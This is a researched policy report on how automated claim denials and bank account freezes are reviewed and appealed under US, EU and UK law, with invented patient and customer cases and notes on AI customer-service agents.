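# Human inspection and appeal of automated claim denials and account restrictions in customer-service AI

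## How automated denials and account restrictions are made, and where a person can step in

An adverse decision refuses a customer something of value. In health insurance, it is usually a denied claim or a refusal of prior authorization, the approval an insurer may require before a patient receives care. In banking, it is an account restriction, meaning a freeze, block, limit or closure that keeps customers from their money. Insurers and banks use software to prepare these decisions and sometimes to carry them out. Increasingly, customers also deal with a customer-service agent about these decisions. This agent is an AI system that converses with customers and can act in the company's systems. How a person can examine or undo what these systems do depends on the law, the systems' engineering and the cost of employing reviewers.

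The best-documented systems do not hold conversations. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. PxDx, used by the insurer Cigna, matches procedure codes with diagnosis codes. According to a lawsuit complaint summarized by the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, it let doctors deny claims in batches. Bank of America's fraud filter froze accounts automatically based on a simple set of flags. Evidence about these systems is useful for understanding the steps around the software, where staff review a case, notify a customer or hear an appeal, because those steps remain when an AI system takes over the phone line. It offers very little information about how an AI customer-service agent behaves in conversation.

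### A nursing-home stay cut short

Margaret, an invented patient, is 83, lives alone and belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, one of the private health plans that the US government pays to cover people entitled to Medicare. In 2022 these plans received more than 46 million requests for prior authorization and denied about 3.4 million of them in whole or in part, according to a 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

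Margaret breaks her hip and has surgery. Her hospital asks the plan to authorize a stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing and therapy. The hospital sends the clinical facts listed in naviHealth's *Clinical Documentation Submission Requirements*, including her diagnosis, signs that she is stable, her usual living setting and how well she can move. naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, manages post-hospital care for several insurers and has been owned by UnitedHealth Group since 2020.

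The software, nH Predict, then produces its estimate by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, as Ross and Herman (2023) reported in a series for the health news outlet STAT. naviHealth's *Can Value Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM* lists outputs that include the length of stay, the hours of therapy per day, the likely setting after discharge and the hours of help the patient will need there. Suppose the tool predicts a 17-day stay for Margaret.

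How the company uses that number is disputed. In *Patients, Medicare coverage and data-supported tools*, naviHealth maintains that nobody uses nH Predict to deny care or determine coverage, and that it is one input among many. Former employees told Ross and Herman that the predicted date became a target after the takeover. Internal documents the reporters obtained set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and former staff said they could be disciplined for missing it. These are journalists' findings, not a court's.

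Two people inside the company can still intervene in Margaret's case. A care coordinator follows her progress and can recommend more days, and a physician reviewer decides whether she still meets Medicare's criteria. In 2021, coordinators complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. According to Ross and Herman, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager told the reporters that the company did not know of the complaint and trains reviewers to read all the documents in a case.

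If the reviewer ends coverage, Margaret gets a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before payment stops. She has until noon on the day before the end date to contest it, according to Medicare's public guide *Fast appeals*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the program, explains on its page *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC* that the specific reasons are in a separate document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, which patients receive only if they appeal. Margaret therefore has to decide whether to appeal before she sees those reasons.

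Her appeal goes straight to external review, where a body independent of the company decides it. Ross and Herman describe appeals as going to the insurer first, but that order applies when a plan refuses to authorize a stay before it begins. The patient then asks the plan to reconsider, and if the plan upholds its refusal or misses its deadline, the case passes automatically to an outside reviewer. For care already under way and about to end, the Medicare Rights Center's *MA Ending Care Appeals Packet* (2026) gives the following order.

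| Level | Who decides | Time to file | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality Improvement Organization, an outside reviewer under contract to Medicare | Noon on the day before care ends | By the day care ends |
| 2 | The same organization, with different staff | 60 days | 14 days |
| 3 | Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals | 60 days | No limit |
| 4 | Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | No limit |
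| 5 | Federal district court | 60 days | No limit |

The missing limits at the upper levels matter a good deal. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old patient whose case Ross and Herman followed, had a predicted stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, and a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" more than a year later. Winning an appeal does not always end the dispute. Gloria Bent said she won two appeals over her husband's nursing-home stay in 2022, then lost a third over a denial that arrived a few days after her second win. Since January 2025, a plan that issues a new notice after a successful appeal has had to explain what specific change in the patient's condition justifies it, according to *Webinar Questions and Answers* from Acentra Health, an outside reviewer.

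### A frozen account

Tom, also invented, makes an unusually large payment to a cryptocurrency exchange. His bank's fraud system gives the payment a risk score. The score passes a threshold, so the system blocks his card and online banking before anyone has looked at the payment. The bank texts Tom to ask whether he made the payment. After he confirms it, a staff member questions him and checks his identity. The bank then releases the account, keeps the block while it investigates, or closes the account.

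The New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) describes a complaint that followed much of this path. In July 2025, a customer named as Isabel made a $1,000 cryptocurrency purchase that triggered a block. She answered the bank's text, spoke to staff the next morning and got her access back. In August, a $2,000 purchase triggered another block. She confirmed the purchase by phone and staff promised to restore access, but later that day the bank blocked her again and emailed that it had begun an investigation. She asked how to access her money and got no response for days, until after she had lodged a complaint. The automated part of the process worked roughly as the bank intended, and the ombudsman considered the fraud inquiries reasonable on both occasions but faulted the bank's communication. In a call of almost 30 minutes, the staff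 member did not clearly explain until near the end that the bank suspected a scam, and the email did not say how she could access her money. The bank paid her $500.

Tom has fewer fixed deadlines to rely on than Margaret. US law requires banks to investigate errors that customers report, but for freezes and closures over suspected fraud, the federal help page *I deposited checks/money orders that were fraudulent or did not clear* refers customers to their account agreement. Reaching a person can be the hardest step. In July 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, reported that some institutions had not told customers about a freeze, which it classed as an unfair practice. The Regulatory Report (2024) quotes the bureau as saying that customer-service staff "were often inaccessible to those with frozen accounts." Some institutions blocked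 calls from numbers linked to frozen accounts or sent them to recordings, according to PaymentsJournal's *Accounts Often Frozen for Weeks on Fraud False Positives, Says CFPB*. It is unclear how common this is, because the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2024) uses the plural "institutions" even where a finding concerns only one.

Customers' complaints are similar, though nobody has tested them the way an examiner tests a bank's files. Knowles (2026), in *After Lombard man says Chase froze over $40K of his money*, reported that more Chase customers had come forward to say the bank froze their funds without cause. In complaints that the Senate Banking Committee published, people whose banks had closed their accounts said they had no way to appeal and had to wait 30 to 60 days for their remaining balance.

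### Explaining, executing and making a decision

A customer-service agent could act at several points in either case, and the oversight it needs depends on which. In its mildest role, it only explains the decision and the next steps, telling Margaret why payment is stopping and how to appeal, or telling Tom which documents the bank wants. A mistake here doesn't change the decision, but it may keep the customer from getting it reversed. Margaret may have a single day between the notice and the deadline, and the texts an agent might draw on disagree about what she can do if she misses it. *Fast appeals* tells patients who miss the deadline to ask their plan for a fast reconsideration, while the bulletin *New NOMNC and DENC Notices Effective January 1* describes additional fast-track rights that let Medicare Advantage members go to the outside reviewer even when they file late. Oversight of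 explanations means checking a sample of the agent's answers against current rules and providing a dependable handoff, the transfer of the conversation from the agent to a person.

The person who receives the handoff also needs some authority. When UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Dolores Millam's nursing-home care in 2020, her daughter made, by her own estimate, 100 phone calls. She told Ross and Herman that for the staff she reached it was "simply a process thing." A polite and accurate AI system would leave a family in the same position if it couldn't connect them to someone who can reopen the case.

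An agent executes a decision when it carries out a choice someone else has made, such as by sending a notice, stopping a payment, placing a block, or lifting one after an identity check succeeds. A supervisor needs to know whether an authorized decision existed, whether the agent applied it to the right customer on the right date, and how quickly staff can undo it. The supervisor should look for contradictions such as Isabel's second block on one August day, which came hours after staff had promised her access. Finding them requires a decision record, which stores the inputs, rules, model outputs, actions and human steps so that a reviewer can reconstruct what happened. Staff can lift a mistaken freeze in minutes if they learn of it, but mistakenly ending Margaret's coverage is harder to undo because she may already have gone home.

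The demands are greatest when the agent itself decides whether Margaret still needs daily skilled care or whether Tom's explanation is believable. In Margaret's case, a person has to examine the medical evidence before coverage ends, and reading the conversation afterwards is not enough. In Tom's case, the bank may have good reason to freeze first, because the money could be gone before anyone looks, but a person then has to examine the case within hours. Insurers told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that their automated tools may only approve requests and that physicians must make any final denial on medical grounds. In mid-2026, two senators asked Humana whether that was still its policy, in a letter published in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal).

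An agent's actual role can differ from the company's label for it. In April 2022, naviHealth instructed the staff who took authorization details by phone not to "guide providers" or give them answers to the questions, with the stated goal of getting members to the appropriate level of care. These staff did not make the decisions, but the decisions rested on the facts they collected, and an AI system following the same instruction would have the same influence. An agent that records Tom's identity check as failed has in practice decided to keep him out of his account, even if that step is labeled "execution" in the flow chart.

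### What inspection, audit and appeal each catch

In an inspection, a person examines one case before the decision takes effect. It is the only form of review that can stop harm before it happens, and its value depends on how much time and freedom the reviewer has. In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved software that points clinicians to the main evidence in a file. According to the minutes, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained, the tool could never be a valid source for approving or denying a case, and it cut review time by six to ten minutes. Clinicians may have saved that time by searching less or by reading less, and the figure alone doesn't show which. A reviewer looking at one file also cannot see whether the same rule has caused errors in many others.

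An audit examines a sample of past decisions to measure how often, and in what way, they were wrong. It can find errors that nobody contested, which may be most of the errors in Medicare Advantage, where patients sought reconsideration of fewer than 10% of denied requests in 2022. In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department sampled denials from 2019 and concluded that 13% of the denied authorization requests met Medicare's rules, which would come to 84,812 requests over the year. An audit can lead a company to fix a rule, but it generally comes too late for the patients in the sample.

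An appeal is a customer's request that the company or an outside body examine a decision again. It brings in facts that the company lacked or ignored. The algorithm had predicted a 15-day stay for Millam, whose doctor had ordered her to keep off her broken leg for at least six weeks. An outside reviewer sided with the insurer. A judge then heard from the family and the nursing home and found that she had still been "a safety risk" and that the insurer should pay in full. By then the bill was almost $40,000. In banking, the missing fact is often what part the customer played in the suspicious payment. *Locked out*, by the British consumer organization Which?, cites a case in which a bank had not considered that the man it marked as a fraudster might be a victim of identity theft.

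The share of appeals that succeed is not the system's error rate, because it leaves out everyone who does not appeal, and those who do are not a random sample. A company can also improve its appeal figures without improving its decisions much. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, with the stated aim of making the correct decision early so that it would not be overturned later. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that the effort might target denials likely to be appealed rather than wrongful denials in general. If so, patients who would have appealed would get the correct decision while others would still be wrongly denied, and only an audit would reveal this.

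### The case for human review and the case for automation

People who want more human review first point to what customers cannot see. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin for free, told Ross and Herman that clients never receive the algorithm's report and that she often finds it only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth responded that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

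They also argue that later payment does not undo the harm. Walter had to spend her life savings and enroll in Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, while her case went on. An executive at Calvary Hospital in New York, which treats dying patients, said that "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary." A frozen account causes harm faster, because people still have to pay for rent and groceries during the investigation.

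Scale is perhaps the strongest consideration, because a careless reviewer harms the people in one queue, while a faulty rule affects every account it covers in the same way on the same day. In 2022 the CFPB found that Bank of America had replaced reasonable investigations with its filter and harmed thousands of legitimate cardholders (*Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*). Customers spent hours on hold, day after day, trying to reach staff who might have noticed the pattern.

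Defenders of automation can point to the same episode, because the CFPB acknowledged a surge of identity theft and false claims against those benefit accounts. A bank under that kind of attack cannot have a person look at every payment first. Outside reviewers also face high volume. Livanta's *Discharge and Service Termination Appeals* puts that one contractor's load at thousands of cases a week. The US surgeon general has suggested that well-designed tools could relieve clinicians of paperwork that contributes to burnout. Defenders can also cite the need to control overuse of care. Nursing homes had long earned more by keeping patients longer, and one former naviHealth coordinator supported the algorithm because most patients want to be at home, where infection risk is lower.

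Consistency is harder to judge. When UnitedHealthcare tested a model for sorting authorization requests in 2021, denials went up. According to the company's committee minutes, this was because the model found evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations treated the increase as a warning sign. The minutes are not enough to show which interpretation is right, though an independent comparison with the medical records could do so.

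Human review costs money, but figures from CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, suggest that the cost is small compared with what denials save. In October 2022 the company estimated that automating as many as 174,000 approvals of hospital admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative work, or about $76 a case. Its 225,000 denials of such claims had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. An insurer with those figures has a much stronger financial reason to keep its denials standing than to automate approvals. The vendor can also have this incentive. Ross and Herman describe how naviHealth, early on, offered to manage patients' care after hospital and share in the insurers' savings. Under this kind of outcome-based pricing, in which the vendor is paid for each defined result, a reviewer who gives Margaret another week in the nursing home reduces the vendor's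 income as well as the insurer's. The same problem would arise with a customer-service agent whose vendor earns a fee for each closed case, since the vendor might not be paid for conversations that the agent hands to a person.

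## What the law requires before and after an adverse decision

An insurer that saves money by denying claims has little financial reason to review its denials, so whether anyone reviews them depends largely on the law. In US health insurance, federal rules usually give the patient a reason, a deadline and an outside reviewer. In US banking, they give comparable protection to customers who dispute a payment, but very little to those whose accounts the bank has frozen or closed. European law regulates automated decisions as such, whatever the industry, though the newest European statute leaves out much of what insurers and banks do with software. These laws bind the company that makes the decision, so a health plan or bank that uses an AI agent to answer the phone has the same duties it had when staff answered.

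### Medicare Advantage

Margaret's plan has a prediction of 17 days, and two regulations govern how the plan may use it. The first, 42 CFR 422.101, requires the plan to base a decision about medical necessity on her medical history, her physicians' recommendations and the clinical notes, along with Medicare's coverage criteria. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, listed this wording as current on July 9, 2026, in *Subpart C—Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*. The plan may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence and reasoning. If it adds criteria to interpret a general Medicare provision, it must also show that their clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including harm from delayed care.

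When a plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, the second regulation, 42 CFR 422.566, requires a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise and a current license to review the decision before the plan issues it. The text cited here is the May 2025 copy on CustomsMobile, a private site that republishes federal regulations. The reviewer need not be a doctor or share the treating doctor's specialty. The insurers told Senate investigators that physicians make every final medical denial, which is more than the rule requires. The requirement covers only refusals, so it does not stop software from approving a request that nobody has read.

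Neither provision mentions algorithms, but CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo the Medicare agency sent to all plans, explains how both apply to them. A plan may use software to predict a length of stay, but it may not end post-hospital care on the prediction alone. Before the plan issues the notice, someone must reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the requirements for that level of care. The memo does not settle who must do the reassessment, or whether reading Margaret's chart is enough.

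The memo also allows the software to check a case against the plan's published criteria, but prohibits it from applying unpublished ones or changing the criteria over time. Using a model that had learned from past denials to apply a stricter test than the published one would therefore break the rules even if a nurse or doctor signed every refusal, and it would take an audit to discover this.

The law firm Manatt, in *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, reads the memo as allowing plans to use AI as a tool, provided they do not fully delegate decisions to it. Much actual practice falls between the two. If a plan's reviewers follow the software's prediction in nearly every case, the plan has not formally delegated anything, but an outsider would need the case files to tell whether the reviewers agreed with the software or deferred to it.

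CMS later proposed a regulation with guardrails for AI, but announced in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes* (2025) that it did not intend to finalize them, though it left open the possibility of future rules. The American Hospital Association (2025) noted that the agency had also deferred its proposals on plans' internal coverage criteria. The existing regulation still requires plans to consider the individual patient, so dropping the guardrails did not make denial by prediction legal. But the clearest statement about algorithms is still in a memo, which the agency can change more easily than a regulation.

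The same 2025 rule requires plans to let patients appeal decisions made during their care. CMS also used the rule to restrict how plans use information gathered after a hospital admission to judge whether the admission was appropriate. Such information can make an admission look unnecessary even when the doctor had good reason to order it.

After a refusal, the plan must give the patient written notice with the specific reasons. Since January 2026 it has had 7 days instead of 14 to answer a standard request covered by the prior authorization rules. It has 72 hours when waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. It can extend either period by up to 14 days in some circumstances. If the plan misses the deadline, the law treats the request as refused, and the patient can appeal.

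The patient then has 60 days to ask the plan to reconsider. Someone who took no part in the first decision must hear the appeal, and if the dispute is about medical necessity, that person must be a physician with appropriate expertise. The patient is therefore guaranteed a physician's review only at this second stage. She may present evidence in person as well as in writing. If the plan stands by its refusal, the case goes to the independent reviewer. A patient who loses there can ask for a hearing before a judge, but a plan cannot.

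According to CMS, in the faster appeal open to Margaret, the plan has the burden of proving that ending coverage is correct and must explain specifically why the care is no longer necessary or covered. A predicted discharge date is weak evidence for this because it reflects how long similar patients stayed and doesn't show whether Margaret can walk to her bathroom yet.

Several of these procedures can begin with a phone call, so they are relevant to customer-service agents. A patient can ask for a coverage decision or an urgent reconsideration orally, and the plan must write down an oral request for urgent treatment and keep it in the case file. When someone complains, the plan must promptly determine whether the complaint is a grievance about service or an appeal against a decision. The rules in the CustomsMobile copy make no exception for calls that software answers. If Margaret's daughter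 tells an AI agent that her mother can't go home yet and the agent logs the call as general dissatisfaction, the family could lose the appeal without knowing they had tried to make one. An auditor would have to read or hear the conversations to find such cases, because the plan's appeal file would have no record of them.

A plan that delegates these duties remains responsible for compliance. Its medical director must be a physician and must ensure that every decision about medical necessity is clinically accurate. Neither provision regulates how the plan pays its vendor.

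### Employer plans and external review

The main rule for the millions of working Americans who get health insurance through a private employer is the federal claims regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1. It protects claimants less than the Medicare rules do before a denial, but in some ways more afterwards. It does not require a health professional, or any other person, to inspect an ordinary claim before the plan denies it. The plan must have safeguards to ensure that it follows its own documents and treats similar claimants consistently, but a well-tested program could meet that requirement.

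The plan has 72 hours to decide an urgent claim, 15 days for other care that needs advance approval, and 30 days for a bill after treatment. The last two deadlines can be extended. A denial notice must give the specific reason and the plan terms behind it. If the plan relied on an internal rule or protocol, the notice must include that rule or offer a free copy. If the denial was on medical grounds, the notice must likewise explain the clinical judgment or offer to explain it.

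Claimants can also get the documents relevant to their claim free of charge. "Relevant" documents include material the plan generated while making the decision, even if nobody relied on it. On a plain reading, that would cover a model's score or predicted length of stay. Access to these records would address the kind of complaint Christine Huberty made about Medicare plans, but members of employer plans have to know to ask for them.

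Members have at least 180 days to appeal. The person who hears the appeal cannot be the one who made the first decision or that person's subordinate. The reviewer must consider the claim afresh, without deferring to the first decision. If the denial rested on a medical judgment, the plan must consult a health professional who had no part in the original decision and does not work under someone who did. A plan could meet these requirements and still give the second reviewer the same software summary that misled the first.

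When an employer plan wants to cut short a course of treatment it has approved, it must give notice early enough for the patient to appeal and get a decision before the treatment ends. Margaret lacks this protection and gets two days' notice.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added external review by an independent organization for denials that involve medical judgment. Under the federal process, the patient has four months to request a review. The reviewer considers the case afresh and must normally decide within 45 days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. Its decision binds the plan. Some employer plans that predate the act are exempt from its appeal rules.

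Under that act's regulations, a plan may not base the hiring, pay or promotion of a claims reviewer or medical expert on the likelihood that he or she will support denials. The organization that conducts external review may not receive financial incentives tied to upholding denials. It is less clear whether an employer plan may pay a software company a share of the savings, because the first prohibition concerns individuals. The federal regulation for Medicaid managed care, 42 CFR 438.210, is broader. It covers both individuals and entities that review the use of care, and forbids paying them in a way that gives them an incentive to deny, limit or discontinue medically necessary services. A vendor's fee per dollar saved would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

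### State laws against denial by software

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the most detailed of the state laws. An insurer may use AI to review requests for care if the tool uses information about the patient's own clinical circumstances and does not rely solely on group data. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. State regulators may inspect the tool, and the insurer must periodically review its performance.

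Other states chose different limits, and the differences matter when software recommends a denial and a person approves it. Nebraska's LB 77, which took effect in 2026, bars AI from being the sole basis of a denial on medical grounds. A reviewer's approval could comply if the reviewer contributed something to the decision. Texas's SB 815 prohibits using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly," so a recommendation that strongly shapes the result might violate it. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial on medical grounds individually, exercising independent medical judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland passed a law in 2025 that resembles California's.

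These laws do not cover everyone in the state. States can regulate insurance policies that an employer buys, but federal law generally keeps them from regulating plans in which the employer pays the claims itself. Federal law also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. SB 1120 would not help Margaret even if she lived in California.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asking officials to prepare legislation that would override them. The order does not itself repeal any state law. A challenge to these particular laws would also have to contend with the states' long-standing role in regulating insurance, which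 Congress confirmed in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945.

### Disputed payments, freezes and closures in the US

Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a customer generally has 60 days to report an error, such as an unauthorized transfer, after the bank sends the statement showing it (12 CFR 1005.11). The bank must investigate promptly and decide within 10 business days. If it provisionally returns the money, it can take up to 45 days, or up to 90 for some transactions, including debit card purchases and transfers from outside the country. Once it finds an error, it has one business day to correct it.

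If the bank finds no error, it must give Tom a written explanation and, if he asks, copies of the documents it relied on. The rule does not require a second person to review the case. Once the bank has followed the procedure, it has no further duty if Tom raises the same error again, with a narrow exception for errors he asserts after receiving information he requested. Tom can sue, and if the dispute is about whether he authorized the payment, the bank must prove that he did. The company also bears the burden of proof in Margaret's appeal, but Tom has to go to court to get that benefit.

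Regulation E requires the bank to investigate but does not say who must do it. Software may gather the evidence, and unlike Medicare's rules, the regulation does not require a qualified person to review a refusal. The bank must still investigate the particular claim, which is why the CFPB could object to Bank of America's filter. Tom may also report the error orally. If he tells an AI agent that he did not make a payment, the bank's deadline for investigating has probably started to run, even if the agent does not classify his statement as an error report. The bank may ask him to confirm the report in writing.

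This procedure does not cover a freeze. The regulation lists the events that count as errors, such as an unauthorized transfer, an incorrect transfer or a bookkeeping mistake, and a bank's decision to block an account is not on the list. Tom acknowledges that he made the cryptocurrency payment himself, so he has no unauthorized transfer to report. His complaint is that the bank won't let him use the rest of his money.

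Tom's rights then depend mostly on the account agreement, which the bank wrote and which usually lets it restrict or close an account when it suspects fraud. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, makes banks liable for failing to carry out a proper payment instruction, but that liability is subject to the terms of the account. Federal law also prohibits unfair practices, such as hiding a freeze from the customer. A regulator can act on a pattern of such cases, but Tom cannot require it to decide his.

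A partial exception applies if the bank closes his account because of a report from a company that screens bank customers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act then requires the bank to tell him so and name the company, and he can dispute errors in that company's file. The bank does not have to take him back if the file is corrected, and the act does not give him the same right to dispute a score the bank calculated from its own records.

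The need to act before the money disappears justifies this freedom at the start of a freeze. That justification is weaker after a day or two, when the money is safe and the remaining question is whether someone should look at Tom's explanation. No general federal rule sets a deadline for the bank to look at it.

### What secrecy about suspicious activity prevents

A bank may also be unable to tell Tom why it acted. US banks must report certain suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, normally within 30 days of detecting them. Under 31 CFR 1020.320, the bank and its employees and agents may not disclose a suspicious-activity report or any information that would reveal its existence. Congress wanted to keep suspects from destroying evidence or moving their money, and the secrecy also protects the employees who file the reports.

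The ban covers only the report and its existence, which is narrower than many customers are led to think. The regulation lets a bank disclose the underlying facts, transactions and documents as long as nobody involved in the transaction learns that the bank reported it. A bank could probably tell Tom that his account is blocked, that it needs proof of where a deposit came from, and how to send it. This is hard to do in practice, because if a bank gives a full explanation to everyone except the customers it has reported, the missing explanation reveals the report. The safest policy for the bank is therefore to send every customer a vague letter, even though that policy is the least useful to customers who have done nothing wrong.

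This creates an unusual problem for an AI customer-service agent. Staff can learn to avoid certain questions, but an agent with access to the bank's notes might confirm a report when a caller asks indirectly, or reveal one by refusing in wording it uses only for those cases. The simplest precaution is to keep information about reports out of the agent's reach. The agent would then have less information than the person who placed the freeze, so a customer who disputes the freeze would still need to reach someone who can see the file, even though that person may not be able to discuss all of it.

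Filing a report does not generally oblige the bank to close the account. The secrecy rule can prevent the bank from explaining its decision, but it does not prevent a second internal review. Someone with access to the file could examine the case and lift a mistaken freeze without telling Tom anything about a report.

### Europe and the UK

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A long account freeze or a denied health claim would probably qualify. Companies can still make such decisions when a contract requires it, the law authorizes it or the person has given explicit consent. The regulation's preamble lists fraud monitoring as a purpose the law may authorize. When a company relies on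 a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result. The person can therefore appeal after the decision, but the company does not have to have someone inspect each case in advance. Decisions that use health data face stricter conditions, usually explicit consent.

A company cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a vendor calculate a score and an employee issue the decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency gave her a score. The agency argued that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the person would have no effective protection,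 since the lender would not know how the agency reached the score and the agency would deny having decided anything.

The ruling could apply well beyond credit. If a European insurer treated a predicted discharge date as a target, the practice former naviHealth employees described, the prediction itself might count as the decision. The insurer would have to show that its reviewers actually departed from the predicted date when the patient's condition required it.

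*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but explaining how far a different value in her data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. For Tom, such an explanation might show that a new payee contributed more to the block than the size of the payment. A bank would no doubt object that this information would also help fraudsters avoid being blocked.

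In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the same decision.

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed rules for human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has delayed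 them to December 2027.

Most of the systems in this field may never come under those duties. The high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but it does not mention private insurers' handling of claims. It covers software that evaluates creditworthiness but expressly excludes software for detecting financial fraud. It also covers systems that public authorities, or private companies acting for them, use to grant or withdraw healthcare benefits. Someone in Margaret's position in Europe could therefore be protected under a public scheme but not under a private policy, even if both used the same program. The separate duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system does not depend on the high-risk list, so it applies to customer-service agents in both industries.

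EU payment law fills part of the gap for Tom. Under Article 68 of the second Payment Services Directive, a bank may block a card or other payment instrument when it suspects fraud, but it must tell the customer and give its reasons, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards. It may withhold this information if disclosing it would compromise security or break another law. It must lift the block once the reasons for it no longer exist.

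The UK kept a similar rule on blocked payments. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows automated decisions more widely than the GDPR does, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A company that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must give the person information about it and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the outcome. These provisions came into force in February 2026.

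For contracts made from April 28, 2026, UK payment providers must generally give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months, and reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. Exceptions include cases of suspected serious crime, and it is an offense to tip off a customer about a money-laundering report in a way that could harm an investigation. A customer who disagrees with a closure can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and whose decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The service also hears disputes about private health insurance claims, so UK banks and health insurers share an outside reviewer that neither has in the US.

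### When human involvement is meaningful

A reviewer who receives a software recommendation every minute, opens no other document and approves all 60 in an hour has taken part in every decision. Whether the company has obeyed the law still depends on which of these texts applies.

Under the Medicare Advantage rules, the company's main problem would be that the reviewer did not read the patient's history and clinical notes, on which the plan must base its decision. Even a reviewer with the right license has little basis for claiming to have considered records they never opened. But the rules set no minimum review time, so a plan could argue that its software had already displayed the relevant notes. California's law leaves less room for that argument because it requires the licensed professional to personally consider the patient's history and circumstances. A reviewer deciding one case a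 minute would struggle to exercise the independent judgment that Arizona requires.

The first decision would not violate the employer-plan rule on that ground alone, but the same ground would matter on appeal, where the second reviewer is not allowed to defer to the first. Regulation E sets a standard for the investigation, so a bank's compliance would depend on whether anything in the process examined Tom's claim. A careful automated check might meet that standard better than an inattentive person would.

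European guidance is the most explicit about token review. Data protection authorities advised in their guidelines on Article 22 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routine approval of automated results does not count as human involvement. The UK act includes "meaningful human involvement" in its text and requires companies to consider how far profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person, produced the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about whether reviewers are able to override the system, rather than whether they ever do.

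None of these texts sets a rate at which reviewers should disagree with the software, and probably none could, since a good tool deserves more agreement than a bad one. A regulator has to examine what the reviewer opened, how long the case took, whether the reviewer could change the result without a penalty, and what happened when the evidence contradicted the software. This requires a decision record that includes the human steps. In the US, an outside reviewer of a health claim may at least ask for the medical evidence, but when a bank freezes an account, there may be nobody outside the bank with a duty to ask for evidence.

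| Decision | Inspection before it takes effect | Explanation | Deadline | Outside appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denial | A health professional reviews refusals on medical grounds | Specific reasons in writing | 7 days for most prior authorization, 72 hours if urgent | Independent reviewer, automatically if the plan upholds its refusal |
| US employer-plan denial | No person required by the federal claims rule | Specific reasons; internal rules and relevant documents on request | 72 hours if urgent, 15 days before care, 30 days after care | External review of medical judgments |
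| US disputed transfer | Investigation, with no reviewer specified | Written findings; documents on request | 10 business days, or up to 45 or 90 days with provisional credit | Court |
| US account freeze or closure | No general requirement | No general requirement; secrecy rules may limit it | No general deadline | No dedicated body; court under the account agreement |
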